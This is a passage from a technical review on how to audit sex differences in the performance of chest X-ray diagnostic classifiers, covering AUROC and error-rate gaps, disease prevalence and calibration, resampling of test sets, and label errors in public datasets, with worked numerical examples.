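| Test data | Test patients | Models tested | Significant in AUROC | Significant in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 11,179 | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 9,810 | 117 | 0 | 55 |
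| PadChest | 13,438 | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 3,000 images, patients unknown | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 2,797 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| All together | 37,841 with recorded sex | 117 | 28 | 106 |

Within a hospital, models rarely ranked one sex's images better than the other's, but they often raised false alarms at different rates for women and men. PadChest was the only dataset with significant AUROC differences between the sexes. Seven of the eight differences were in models for cardiomegaly, where AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women.

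Sensitivity differed significantly between the sexes in 54 of the 117 models over all patients, about half as many as for the false positive rate. The sensitivity gaps were not necessarily smaller, because sensitivity is estimated only from images with the finding, which are usually a small minority. For example, 2,665 images in the released ChestX-ray8 test set show a pneumothorax and 22,931 do not, so the false positive rate can be estimated much more precisely.

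The sex with fewer false alarms usually also had lower sensitivity, which supports the threshold explanation. This happened in 102 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 87 of 117 in CheXpert, compared with about 59 expected if the two rates were unrelated. Using one threshold for both sexes produces this pattern when one sex has lower scores overall, as in the example with shifted scores. A model that recognized disease less well in one sex would tend to make more errors of both kinds in that sex.

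Age and X-ray view do not explain the gap in false alarms between women and men. Hospitals take some chest X-rays from front to back, often of patients who cannot stand, and others from back to front. When the team compared women and men within the same hospital, age band and view, and averaged the results, the false positive rate still differed significantly in more than 100 models. No model had a significant difference in AUROC. Sensitivity differed in 28 to 43 models, depending on which of these factors the team held fixed.

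The 28 significant AUROC differences over all patients mostly result from mixing hospitals. An AUROC over mixed data also compares sick patients in one hospital with healthy patients in another. Suppose a model gives higher scores to all images from hospital A. If most of the sick women come from A and most of the healthy women from B, the women's AUROC will look high even if the model ranks both sexes equally well in each hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each hospital separately. The same caution applies to the small gap of the pooled model in *CheXclusion*, whose test set also mixed three hospitals.

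The team also applied a simpler version of its test to published audits, using only the reported values and group sizes. Of 34 differences in AUROC, across several types of medical image, only one was significant. This was a sex difference of 0.014 for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, from a benchmark by Zong and colleagues, and it was no longer significant under a more cautious estimate of the sampling error. Of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were significant.

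In the 2021 underdiagnosis audit, the underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR differed by 0.122 between four groups defined by race and sex. Chance would produce a difference of about 0.036 after an adjustment for repeated images. The groups therefore differed by more than chance, but the test does not separate the part due to sex from the part due to race.

### What these tests leave open

The analysis does not show whether the models miss disease more often in women or in men, or whether the direction varies. Lotfinia and colleagues report absolute differences. For sex, they also count how often the same group has both the lower false positive rate and the lower sensitivity, but they do not name the group. An auditor who adapts their method should keep the sign of the gap.

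The 117 models are also not independent confirmations, because they share test patients and 13 models share each encoder. All are simple classifiers on frozen networks, with a threshold chosen for 80% sensitivity rather than for clinical use. A network trained end to end on X-rays, like those in *CheXclusion*, could learn to rank patients of one sex less accurately. Pretraining for two of the encoders also included many of the test images. Without these two encoders, one sex difference in AUROC became significant in one of the analyses by hospital and view, but the general pattern stayed the same.

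A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of equality. The team reports a critical value for each test, which is the smallest difference that would normally be significant before correction for multiple tests. For the sex difference in AUROC, averaged over the hospitals, the median critical value was 0.035. In the earlier example with normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.826 in women and 0.856 in men would give a sensitivity of 0.735 in women and 0.788 in men at the same false positive rate. The test could easily overlook this AUROC difference of 0.03, even though the model would miss about five more cases per 100 in women than in men.

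The team checked how often its method detects a difference in ranking by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest race group. When the noise produced a typical AUROC difference of 0.042, only 25% of tests were significant. When the typical difference was 0.078, 64% were. Tests comparing the sexes should detect differences more often because both groups are large.

Lack of data is a likely reason for the row of zeros for ChestX-ray8, which has the fewest patients of the five datasets and about nine images per patient. PadChest has nearly five times as many patients, with fewer than two images per patient, and the tests detected differences in both measures. ChestX-ray8 might have smaller sex differences than the other datasets, but this analysis cannot show whether it does.

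Other evidence on ChestX-ray8 conflicts. Weng and colleagues trained networks end to end and tested them with one image per patient. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was higher in men whether the training images showed only men, only women or both equally. In CheXpert, it was higher in women. When the team also tested each model on the other dataset, large gaps appeared only on ChestX-ray8 images, regardless of which dataset the model was trained on. This suggests that the gaps come from the ChestX-ray8 test images or labels rather than the network.

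Pedersen and colleagues, by contrast, found no notable sex difference in AUROC for the same disease in the same dataset. Like Lotfinia's team, they used a frozen encoder and the released test set. Both studies with frozen encoders therefore disagree with the one that trained its networks fully. The choice of images also differed, because Weng's team preferred an image with the disease whenever a patient had one. Repeating the test with both kinds of network on the same images would show whether the training method or the choice of images explains the disagreement.

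When an audit finds no significant gap, the auditor can make the result more useful by stating which gaps the data rule out. Modenesi and colleagues do this by checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. For example, the interval for the sex gap in sensitivity of Haupt and colleagues' pneumonia model ran from −0.090 to +0.049. The model passes with a tolerance of 0.10 in either direction but not with 0.05, because the test set was too small to show whether the gap is within that limit.

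### Locating the gap in a single model

For one model and one finding, an auditor can start with the signs of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. If both rates are lower for women, their scores are probably lower overall, and the sensitivity gap arises mainly at the threshold. If women have lower sensitivity but a higher false positive rate, a shift in scores cannot explain both gaps, and the model ranks women's images less well. Both gaps are subject to sampling error, so the auditor should resample patients to check whether their signs hold.

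An auditor can split a sensitivity gap into two parts by comparing the sexes at the same false positive rate. Any gap that remains at that rate comes from how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones within each sex, and the rest of the original gap comes from the threshold. Each sex's ROC curve gives its sensitivity at the shared rate. If a paper reports only error rates, the auditor can estimate these sensitivities by assuming that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread in sick and healthy patients.

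In the pneumonia audit, the sensitivity was 0.80 in women and 0.82 in men, and the false positive rates were 0.292 and 0.220. Under the normal assumption, the means of the scores of sick and healthy patients lie this many standard deviations apart:

- women: Φ⁻¹(0.80) + Φ⁻¹(0.708) = 0.84 + 0.55 = 1.39
- men: Φ⁻¹(0.82) + Φ⁻¹(0.780) = 0.92 + 0.77 = 1.69.

These distances imply AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.884, almost the same as the measured 0.837 and 0.882, so the assumption fits this model well. If the threshold for women were raised to match the men's false positive rate of 0.220, their sensitivity would be Φ(1.39 − 0.77) = 0.73. The ranking part of the gap is therefore 0.73 − 0.82 = −0.09. The common threshold gives women a higher false positive rate than men, which raises their sensitivity by 0.07 and leaves the measured gap of −0.02.

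Sampling error also limits this conclusion. The published interval for the AUROC difference runs from 0.002 to 0.091, so the ranking part could be close to zero. The split depends on which sex is used as the reference. If the men's threshold is instead moved to match the women's false positive rate, the ranking part is −0.07.

A gap can also arise in only some of the images. Modenesi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. One sex may have more of the images on which the model does badly for everyone, or the model may do worse for one sex among similar images. To separate the two, they group similar images without using the patient's sex or the model's errors, then compare women and men within each group.

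They applied this to two public classifiers for pleural effusion on ChestX-ray8, with one image per patient, and measured whether the predicted probabilities were too high or too low. The predictions showed no detectable error on average. But in one group with 3% of the images, both models' predictions were 23 to 28 percentage points too low. In another group, mostly front-to-back views, the predictions were 5 to 8 points too high.

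No tested group showed a significant difference between women and men, but the team tested a group only if it had at least 100 images of each sex, and at least 10 expected positives and 10 expected negatives for each. In one of the team's two ways of grouping the images, 53% of women's images and 41% of men's were in groups too small to compare or in no group. By the same rule, an auditor of the *CheXclusion* test set, which has about six hernia images per sex, would have to list hernia as untested instead of reporting a gap.

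## Checking the role of class prevalence

Training data can produce a sex gap in two ways. A network trained mostly on men's X-rays may read women's less well, and one trained on data in which a disease is rarer in women may give women lower scores for it. Papers call both problems "imbalance", but an auditor has three separate quantities to check. The table gives them for consolidation in ChestX-ray8, calculated from the 4,667 images with that finding and the 45% share of women in *CheXclusion*.

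| Quantity | Consolidation in ChestX-ray8 | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women in the dataset | 43.5% of images | How well the model reads women's X-rays in general |
| Share of women among images with the finding | 45% | How many examples of the disease in women the model learns from |
| Prevalence within each sex | 4.3% of women's images, 4.1% of men's | How high the model's scores are for each sex |

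Balancing one of these quantities does not balance the others. If a dataset has as many women as men, and a disease affects 10% of the men and 5% of the women, only a third of the cases are in women.

### The share of women in the training images

Larrazabal and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 models on sets of ChestX-ray8 images that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. In each split, women and men had the same number of images with each disease, so they differed in anatomy but not in disease prevalence.

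Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC in women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, its AUROC, averaged over the 14 diseases, was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Training on a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and with the CheXpert dataset.

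The balanced result suggests that men's images can replace up to half of the women's images with little loss for women. Women account for more than 40% of each public dataset, which is closer to balance than the 25% at which the team found a loss. The experiment did not test shares between 25% and 50%, so it does not rule out a small effect at these levels.

Larrazabal and colleagues measured AUROC, not sensitivity, so their result does not show how many sick women a model misses at a common threshold. They also compared different models on the same test patients, rather than women with men under one model. A balanced training set could give each sex its own best AUROC and still leave a gap between them.

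Later experiments found a weaker effect. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, then continued its training on 22,353 images, varying the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Continuing on images of only one sex, rather than none of that sex, raised AUROC for that sex by 0.002 and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 0.004. The same comparison for X-ray view showed larger gains of 0.012 in AUROC and 0.034 in balanced accuracy.

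They argue that a group's share matters when the network represents that group's images differently from the rest. They measure this difference by ε, the total variation distance between the two groups' internal representations among images with the same label. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If two models use the same representation and differ only in the last layer, a group's accuracy can differ between them by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy. This bound is loose in practice. In their test with handwritten digits, ε was about 0.085 even for groups that the network was not expected to distinguish, which would allow a difference of 0.17. The correlation they observed across groups is better evidence, since the sexes were less separated than the views and their shares also mattered less.

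Their "0% women" condition is also less extreme than it sounds, because the network had already trained on 33,237 images of both sexes. They studied one finding, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues averaged results over 14. Both results could therefore be right, because adding women's X-rays may improve accuracy on women when a network has trained on none, but help little once it has trained on many.

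*Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (2022) describes a similar experiment on COVID-19, with 11 sex mixes and 1,400 images in each. Accuracy was between 0.970 and 0.989 whatever the mix, and the researchers concluded that sex had no clear influence. Three features of the design weaken that conclusion:

- The main results give accuracy for all patients together, so they cannot show a gap between women and men.
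- Each test set was a fifth of the 1,400 images and apparently had the same sex mix as the training set. A model trained only on men would then have faced only other men.
- The COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and the comparison images from a selection of ChestX-ray8. A network could score well by recognizing the source of an image, which would work equally well for both sexes.

Comparing datasets with different shares of women is weaker evidence than varying the share within one dataset. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better results for men in CheXpert, ChestX-ray8 and PadChest. It links the smaller difference in the last two to their more even sex distribution. But the share of women in ChestX-ray8 is only three percentage points higher than in CheXpert, and the datasets also differ in hospitals, patients and labels.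 In the pneumothorax experiment by Weng and colleagues, the gap on ChestX-ray8 persisted even when all the training images were of women.

### The share of women among patients with a finding

*CheXclusion* presents a test as evidence on the imbalance explanation, but the test concerns a different quantity from the one Larrazabal and colleagues varied. For each group of patients in each dataset, the paper calculates the correlation, across findings, between the group's share of the patients with a finding and the group's gap in sensitivity for that finding. A positive correlation means that the model does relatively well for a group on findings where the group makes up a large share of the cases.

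They calculated 33 correlations. The number fits one test for sex in each of the three datasets and one in the pooled data, with the rest for age, race and insurance. After the Bonferroni correction, a correlation needed a p-value below 0.0015 to be significant. Six were significant, with values from 0.766 to 0.936. Five of these were for age groups, one was for the race category "Other", and none was for sex.

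This result does not exclude a link for sex, because the test could detect only a very strong one. The p-value of a correlation r over n findings comes from

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With 14 findings, r must be above about 0.76 to reach p < 0.0015, which means the women's share must account for about 58% of the variation in the gaps. With the 8 labels of the pooled data, r must exceed about 0.91. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test with 14 findings would detect it only about 1 time in 15. Sampling error in the gaps makes detection harder still, and the women's share may vary too little from one finding to the next to reveal a trend.

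Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also point to consolidation, nodule and pneumothorax in ChestX-ray8. Women make up 45% of the patients with each finding, but the gaps differ widely, at −0.155, −0.079 and +0.047. Part of the difference may be chance. The gaps for consolidation and pneumothorax differ by 0.202, with a standard error of about 0.084, or 0.12 after the correction for repeated images described above. With the corrected standard error, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, and the team picked the three findings by inspection.

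### When a finding is rarer in one sex

A difference in prevalence between the sexes can create a sensitivity gap even if the model ranks women's and men's images equally well. Suppose 10% of men and 5% of women have a disease, and X-rays show it equally clearly in both. As in the earlier examples, the evidence x has a mean of 0 in healthy patients and 1.5 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the AUROC within each sex is 0.856. This time, the model can tell a woman's X-ray from a man's, and it is calibrated within each sex, so a score of 9% means a 9% risk for women and men alike.

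A calibrated model has to combine the evidence in the image with the prevalence p in the patient's sex:

log odds of disease = ln(p / (1 − p)) + 1.5x − 1.125.

For a man at x = 0.7, this gives −2.197 + 1.05 − 1.125 = −2.272, a 9.3% chance of disease. A woman starts from −2.944 instead of −2.197, because the disease is rarer in women. She reaches the same 9.3% only at x = 1.198. If the hospital flags everyone with at least a 9.3% chance, the threshold in terms of evidence is therefore 0.7 for men and 1.198 for women:

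- sensitivity in men = Φ(1.5 − 0.7) = 0.788
- sensitivity in women = Φ(1.5 − 1.198) = 0.619.

The sex gap is −0.169, even though the model uses the image optimally and applies the same cutoff to everyone. The last column of the table shows what happens if the hospital lowers the cutoff for women until their sensitivity equals the men's.

| | Men | Women, same cutoff | Women, same sensitivity as men |
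|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk that the model flags | 9.3% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Sensitivity | 0.788 | 0.619 | 0.788 |
| False positive rate | 0.242 | 0.115 | 0.242 |
| Per 1,000 patients: sick | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| sick and flagged | 79 | 31 | 39 |
| sick and missed | 21 | 19 | 11 |
| healthy and flagged | 218 | 110 | 230 |

With the common cutoff, the model misses a larger share of sick women than of sick men, but slightly fewer sick women than sick men per 1,000 patients. Making sensitivity equal for both sexes would find about 8 more sick women and cause 120 more false alarms.

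The effect is larger when the image is less informative about the disease, because the model then relies more on prevalence. With the same prevalences and 9.3% cutoff, the sensitivities vary with the separation between sick and healthy patients as follows.

| Separation | AUROC within each sex | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.760 | 0.717 | 0.432 | −0.286 |
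| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.788 | 0.619 | −0.169 |
| 2.5 | 0.961 | 0.900 | 0.837 | −0.063 |

### Whether classifiers use the patient's sex

The example requires a model that recognizes sex from the X-ray, and networks trained only to detect disease do contain information about sex. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the internal features of a CheXpert network with an AUROC of 0.93. This does not show that the network uses the information to detect disease. In their study of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, Glocker and colleagues also predicted sex with an AUROC above 0.90 from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which cannot have learned any link between sex and lung disease.

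They then compared the "No Finding" scores that a disease model trained on CheXpert gave women and men, and found no significant difference in distribution. This would be expected if sex was of little use to the model, since *From Detection to Mitigation* describes prevalence in CheXpert as similar in both sexes.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a second network to predict sex and race as well as disease. Its AUROC for "No Finding" was almost unchanged, at 0.86 in women and 0.87 in men, which they took as a sign that sex carries little information about disease. Among patients without a "No Finding" label, this network labeled 23% of women and 18% of men as healthy at the common threshold, while the disease-only network labeled 20% of each sex as healthy. Making sex more prominent in training was thus associated with an underdiagnosis gap of 5 percentage points.

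### Calibration against equal sensitivity

The conflict in the example is general. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that, unless two groups have equal prevalence or prediction is perfect, no score can meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in both groups, sick patients have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients have the same average score in both groups.

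The proof is short. Let a be the average score of healthy patients and b that of sick patients, each the same for women and men. In a calibrated model, the average score of a whole group equals its prevalence. For the men and women in the example, this gives

- men: 0.90a + 0.10b = 0.10, so b = 1 − 9a
- women: 0.95a + 0.05b = 0.05, so b = 1 − 19a.

Both equations hold only if a = 0 and b = 1, so every healthy patient scores 0 and every sick patient scores 1. If women and men had equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates at every threshold, the average score of healthy patients would be the same for both sexes, as would the average score of sick patients. A calibrated, imperfect model therefore cannot have equal rates at every threshold when prevalence differs. It can still have equal sensitivity at one threshold, for example if it ranks women's images better and this makes up for the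 lower prevalence among women.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes more generally that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, a single threshold will usually produce different error rates, and that those differences reflect the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness because they require a lower threshold for the group with the lower prevalence, regardless of what its members have at stake. In the example, equalizing either false positive rates or sensitivity would require the hospital to flag women at a 4.7% risk but men only at 9.3%.

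Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take the opposite position in *CheXclusion*, applying equality of opportunity however common the disease is in each group. This would clearly appeal to a woman who is ill, whose chance of detection in the example is 17 points lower than a man's because the disease is less common among women.

Their position treats two patients with the same risk differently. If a 4.7% risk justifies a second look at a woman's X-ray, it should presumably justify one for a man. But if the hospital lowers the cutoff to 4.7% for everybody, sensitivity in men rises to 0.903 and the gap returns, at −0.115. A different cutoff for women needs a medical reason, such as greater harm from a missed diagnosis or less harm from a false alarm.

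The argument for a common cutoff depends on the model having learned the right prevalence. If radiologists recorded the disease less often in women than it occurs, a model calibrated to their reports would understate women's risk, and the calibration check would not reveal it. Prevalence also differs between hospitals. If the model from the example is used at a hospital where 10% of both sexes have the disease, it still flags women only once x reaches 1.198, a risk of 18% at this hospital, while it flags men at a risk of 9.3%. The gap in sensitivity remains −0.169, but a difference in prevalence no longer justifies it.

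### Checking calibration in each sex

Calibration can distinguish a gap caused by prevalence from one caused by scores that are wrong for one sex. The auditor sorts the test images into bands by score and compares the shares of women and men in each band who have the finding. The shares are equal in the prevalence example but differ in the earlier example, where women's scores were 0.3 too low for no medical reason. If 10% of both sexes were ill in that earlier example, men at the threshold of 0.7 would have a 9.3% risk and women a 13.9% risk. Both examples give women lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms, so the error rates alone cannot distinguish them.

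*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) includes calibration in its audit because a model that underestimates risk in one group leads to undertreatment of that group at a fixed threshold. It uses the expected calibration error, the average distance between the score and the observed frequency, which does not show whether scores are too high or too low. An auditor should therefore also report the direction of the error for women.

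A model can do well on this check and still be poor. In the example, a model that gave every woman a score of 5% and every man 10% would be perfectly calibrated but would detect nothing from the image. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) states formally that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a predictor to be the best possible. The auditor therefore still needs the AUROC for each sex.

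Some models' scores also need adjusting before the check. Lotfinia and colleagues weighted the training images so that those with and without a finding counted equally overall, which pushes the scores for rare findings far above the true risk. An auditor can correct this by converting the scores to probabilities with one function for both sexes. A separate function for each sex would remove the difference the check is meant to detect.

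### How much prevalence could explain in ChestX-ray8

An auditor can also estimate the gap that prevalence alone would cause and compare it with the measured one. In the model used above, a difference in prevalence moves the threshold for one sex by

shift = ln(odds ratio) / separation,

where the odds ratio compares the odds of having the finding in men with the odds in women, and the separation is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). For the example, this is ln(2.11) / 1.5 = 0.498, the difference between 0.7 and 1.198.

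For the three findings for which 45% of the images were of women, the difference in prevalence should produce almost no gap. Women make up 43.5% of all images in ChestX-ray8, so each of these findings is about 6% more common in women than in men. With the AUROCs in *CheXclusion* and an assumed sensitivity near 0.5, where a given shift has the largest effect, the predicted gap is about +0.02 for each finding. The reported gaps for consolidation and nodule have the opposite sign, so lower prevalence in women did not cause them.

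The role of prevalence is less clear for pneumothorax. In the counts by Pedersen and colleagues given earlier, women account for 49% of the pneumothorax images, not 45%, which would make pneumothorax about 24% more common in women. The predicted gap then rises to about +0.05, close to the reported +0.047. Chance alone produces an average gap of this size for pneumothorax, so the match may be a coincidence.

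For cardiomegaly, where the direction of the gap is unclear, the calculation can start from the gap and find the difference in prevalence needed to produce it. With an AUROC of 0.915, a gap of 0.393 would require the odds of an enlarged heart to be at least 7.4 times as high in one sex as in the other. If the published figure is twice the difference, the gap is 0.197 and the odds ratio at least 2.6. A ratio of 7.4 seems implausible. In the mixed training set mentioned earlier, which includes ChestX-ray8, 53% of the cardiomegaly images were of women. Prevalence could explain at most a modest part of such a gap.

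These estimates assume normal distributions, equal separation in both sexes and a model that makes full use of the patient's sex. If a model used sex only partly, prevalence would cause a smaller gap in sensitivity.

### Resampling the test set

Glocker and colleagues trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, and measured sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.20 across all patients. To try to remove the effect of patient mix without changing the models, they then drew new test sets, with replacement, in which White, Asian and Black patients were equally numerous and had similar ages and disease prevalence. They did not match women and men on these features, so the results by sex are a by-product of a comparison by race.

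| Dataset and label | Test set | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | Sex gap | FPR, women | FPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Original | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Resampled | 0.78 | 0.76 | +0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | Original | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| | Resampled | 0.83 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| CheXpert, "No Finding" | Original | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
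| | Resampled | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, "No Finding" | Original | 0.78 | 0.74 | +0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| | Resampled | 0.77 | 0.73 | +0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The sex gaps for pleural effusion were close to zero before and after resampling. For "No Finding", the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate. In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was 0.02 higher in women in both test sets, the same direction as in the 2021 audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Resampling had a clearer effect on the differences between racial groups, which almost disappeared for "No Finding" in CheXpert.

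The original MIMIC-CXR result for pleural effusion fits the prevalence explanation. In the MIMIC-CXR sample of Alloula and colleagues, 20% of women's images and 25% of men's showed an effusion. With an AUROC of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.22 in men, the formula predicts a false positive rate of 0.18 in women, the rate Glocker and colleagues measured. It also predicts a sensitivity of 0.80 in women, compared with the measured 0.83. The measured sensitivity is probably higher because the model ranked women's images better, with an AUROC of 0.91 in women and 0.89 in men.

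If the model learned this difference from its training data, a model trained on CheXpert, where prevalence is similar in both sexes, should show less of it on the same MIMIC-CXR images. Glocker and colleagues ran this test and found closer false positive rates, 0.19 in women and 0.21 in men. The reverse test does not support the explanation. The model trained on MIMIC-CXR should have had lower rates for women than for men in CheXpert, but its false positive rate was 0.20 in both and its sensitivity was slightly higher in women (0.75 against 0.73). These differences are only a few hundredths, and the rates are published to two decimals.

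Adding or removing healthy patients at random does not change sensitivity at a fixed threshold, because sensitivity is calculated only from images with the finding. Prevalence in the test set does not affect the false positive rate or the AUROC either. Equalizing prevalence can change these measures only if it also changes which sick or healthy patients are in the test set, or if the team resets the threshold afterward, as Glocker and colleagues appear to have done. It cannot remove a difference in prevalence that the model learned in training.

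*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) rebalances its MIMIC-CXR test set so that differences in AUROC reflect the model and not skewed prevalence, but prevalence alone would not have distorted the AUROC. Rebalancing helps if it also evens out age or disease severity, and an audit should state which of these it matched.

Resampling with replacement also makes the results look more certain than they are. To give Black patients the same weight as White patients in CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues had to repeat many of the 2,746 test images from Black patients. The confidence interval for the "No Finding" AUROC in Black patients then narrowed from 0.87–0.90 to 0.88–0.89, although the test set contained no new patients.

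To apply the method to sex, an auditor should match women and men on age, separately for patients with and without the finding, and keep the threshold the hospital will use. Matching may change little in ChestX-ray8. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that women aged 60 or over account for 9.4% of the dataset's images and all patients of that age for 23.6%, so patients aged 60 or over account for about 22% of women's images and 25% of men's.

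To measure the effect of prevalence itself, the team would need to train two models, one on images in which the finding is equally common in women and men and one on images with the original prevalences. It would then compare the models' sex gaps in sensitivity on the same test patients. The splits by Larrazabal and colleagues, which have equal numbers of diseased images for each sex, already provide the training data for the first model.

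## Checking labels, repeated images, treatment devices and anatomy

A sex gap in sensitivity can also come from the test data. The labels may be wrong more often for one sex, a few patients may supply many of the images, a chest drain may reveal the diagnosis, or breast tissue may make the lungs harder to see. Critics of the 2021 underdiagnosis audit raised the problem of wrong labels, and later experiments on ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert looked for the other causes.

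### The dispute over the 2021 audit

The 2021 audit found more underdiagnosis in women in every setting except ChestX-ray8. In 2022, *Nature Medicine* published two critical comments on it. In one, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the audit's design could not show whether the models were biased, because three kinds of difference between groups in the data could each raise a group's underdiagnosis rate. Groups can differ in size and age (population shift), in how common each disease is (prevalence shift), or in how often doctors wrongly record their disease as absent (annotation shift).

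These causes call for different remedies. Under population and prevalence shift, a pattern in the image means the same disease in every group, so a developer can resample the data, reweight the training or adjust the thresholds. Under annotation shift, the same pattern is labelled "disease" in one group and "No Finding" in another, and Bernhardt and colleagues see new labels as the most effective remedy, perhaps the only one. As an example of the other two shifts, they report that, depending on race, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in CheXpert have the label "No Finding", compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. They therefore expect a common threshold to give different error rates by age, even if every label is correct.

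Bernhardt and colleagues' main objection is that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test images have the same kinds of label errors as the training images. If a model had learned to miss disease in women, its predictions would match test labels with the same omissions, and the audit might find no gap. A fair model would detect disease in women wrongly labelled healthy, and the audit would count those detections as errors. Bernhardt and colleagues add that if the test labels are reliable, the training labels must be too, since both come from the same pool, and the model would then have had no bias to learn. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can treat the sexes differently even when every label is correct, for example when a disease is rarer in one of them.

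In the other comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued that an auditor must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a group. Age is an obvious candidate, since the 2021 audit found that underdiagnosis was highest in the youngest patients in two of its four settings.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied in the same journal. According to *Diagnosis*, a news item by Lee (2022) in the magazine *The Pathologist*, they agreed with several points, including those about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training with biased data, and the use of language software to produce the "No Finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must address them before clinical use. Their original article had already warned that nobody had checked the labeling software separately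 in each patient group, and that labels taken from clinical records may contain the doctors' own underdiagnosis. The two sides agree on much of the evidence but disagree on how much a higher underdiagnosis rate means when its cause is unknown.

### How wrong labels hide a gap or create one

An invented test set of 400 women and 400 men shows what each kind of label error does. In each sex, 100 people have a disease, which is clear on 70 of their X-rays and subtle on 30. The radiologists reported every case in men but only the clear ones in women, so 30 sick women have a negative label.

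In both sexes, model A detects 90% of clear cases and 50% of subtle ones, and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. Model B, trained on reports with the same omission, does as well as model A on men but never detects a subtle case in a woman.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity, women | 78 of 100 = 78% | 63 of 100 = 63% |
| True sensitivity, men | 78 of 100 = 78% | 78 of 100 = 78% |
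| True sex gap | 0 | −0.15 |
| Measured sensitivity, women | 63 of 70 = 90% | 63 of 70 = 90% |
| Measured sensitivity, men | 78 of 100 = 78% | 78 of 100 = 78% |
| Measured sex gap | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Measured false positive rate, women | 45 of 330 = 13.6% | 30 of 330 = 9.1% |
| Measured false positive rate, men | 30 of 300 = 10% | 30 of 300 = 10% |

The labels make model A appear more sensitive in women than in men, although it is equally sensitive in both, and they hide model B's lower sensitivity in women. The two models have identical measured sensitivities and differ only in their measured false positive rates. This difference makes model A look worse, because 15 of its 45 apparent false positives in women are correct detections.

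The missing labels distort sensitivity because they belong to the hard cases. If the radiologists had overlooked 30 sick women at random, the fair model would still have detected 78% of the remaining 70, and the measured gap would be zero. The model's false positive rate in women would rise to about 16%.

Healthy patients recorded as sick lower the measured sensitivity. Suppose that 10% of the positive labels in women are wrong, perhaps because the software misread the report, and that the model detects 80% of real cases and flags 10% of healthy patients. Its measured sensitivity in women is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. If the men's labels are correct, the measured gap is −0.07 even though the model detects disease equally well in both sexes.

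The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a reported disease whom the model labels healthy. Missing disease labels remove sick patients from this calculation, so they would raise the women's rate only if the removed cases were easier to detect than the rest. A fair model tested on under-reported women would also show more overdiagnosis in women, but the 2021 audit found less of it in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Under-reporting in the test set alone is therefore a poor explanation for the higher underdiagnosis rate in women. Other possible explanations are under-reporting in the training set, differences in age and prevalence, and healthy women recorded as sick. As Bernhardt and colleagues point out, the audit's results cannot show which of these is responsible.

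### What a model learns from missing labels

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested how under-reporting in the training labels affects models. They changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on the original labels. In the chest X-ray comparisons by sex, they changed the women's labels. They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and patient attribute, some of which used skin or retina photographs.

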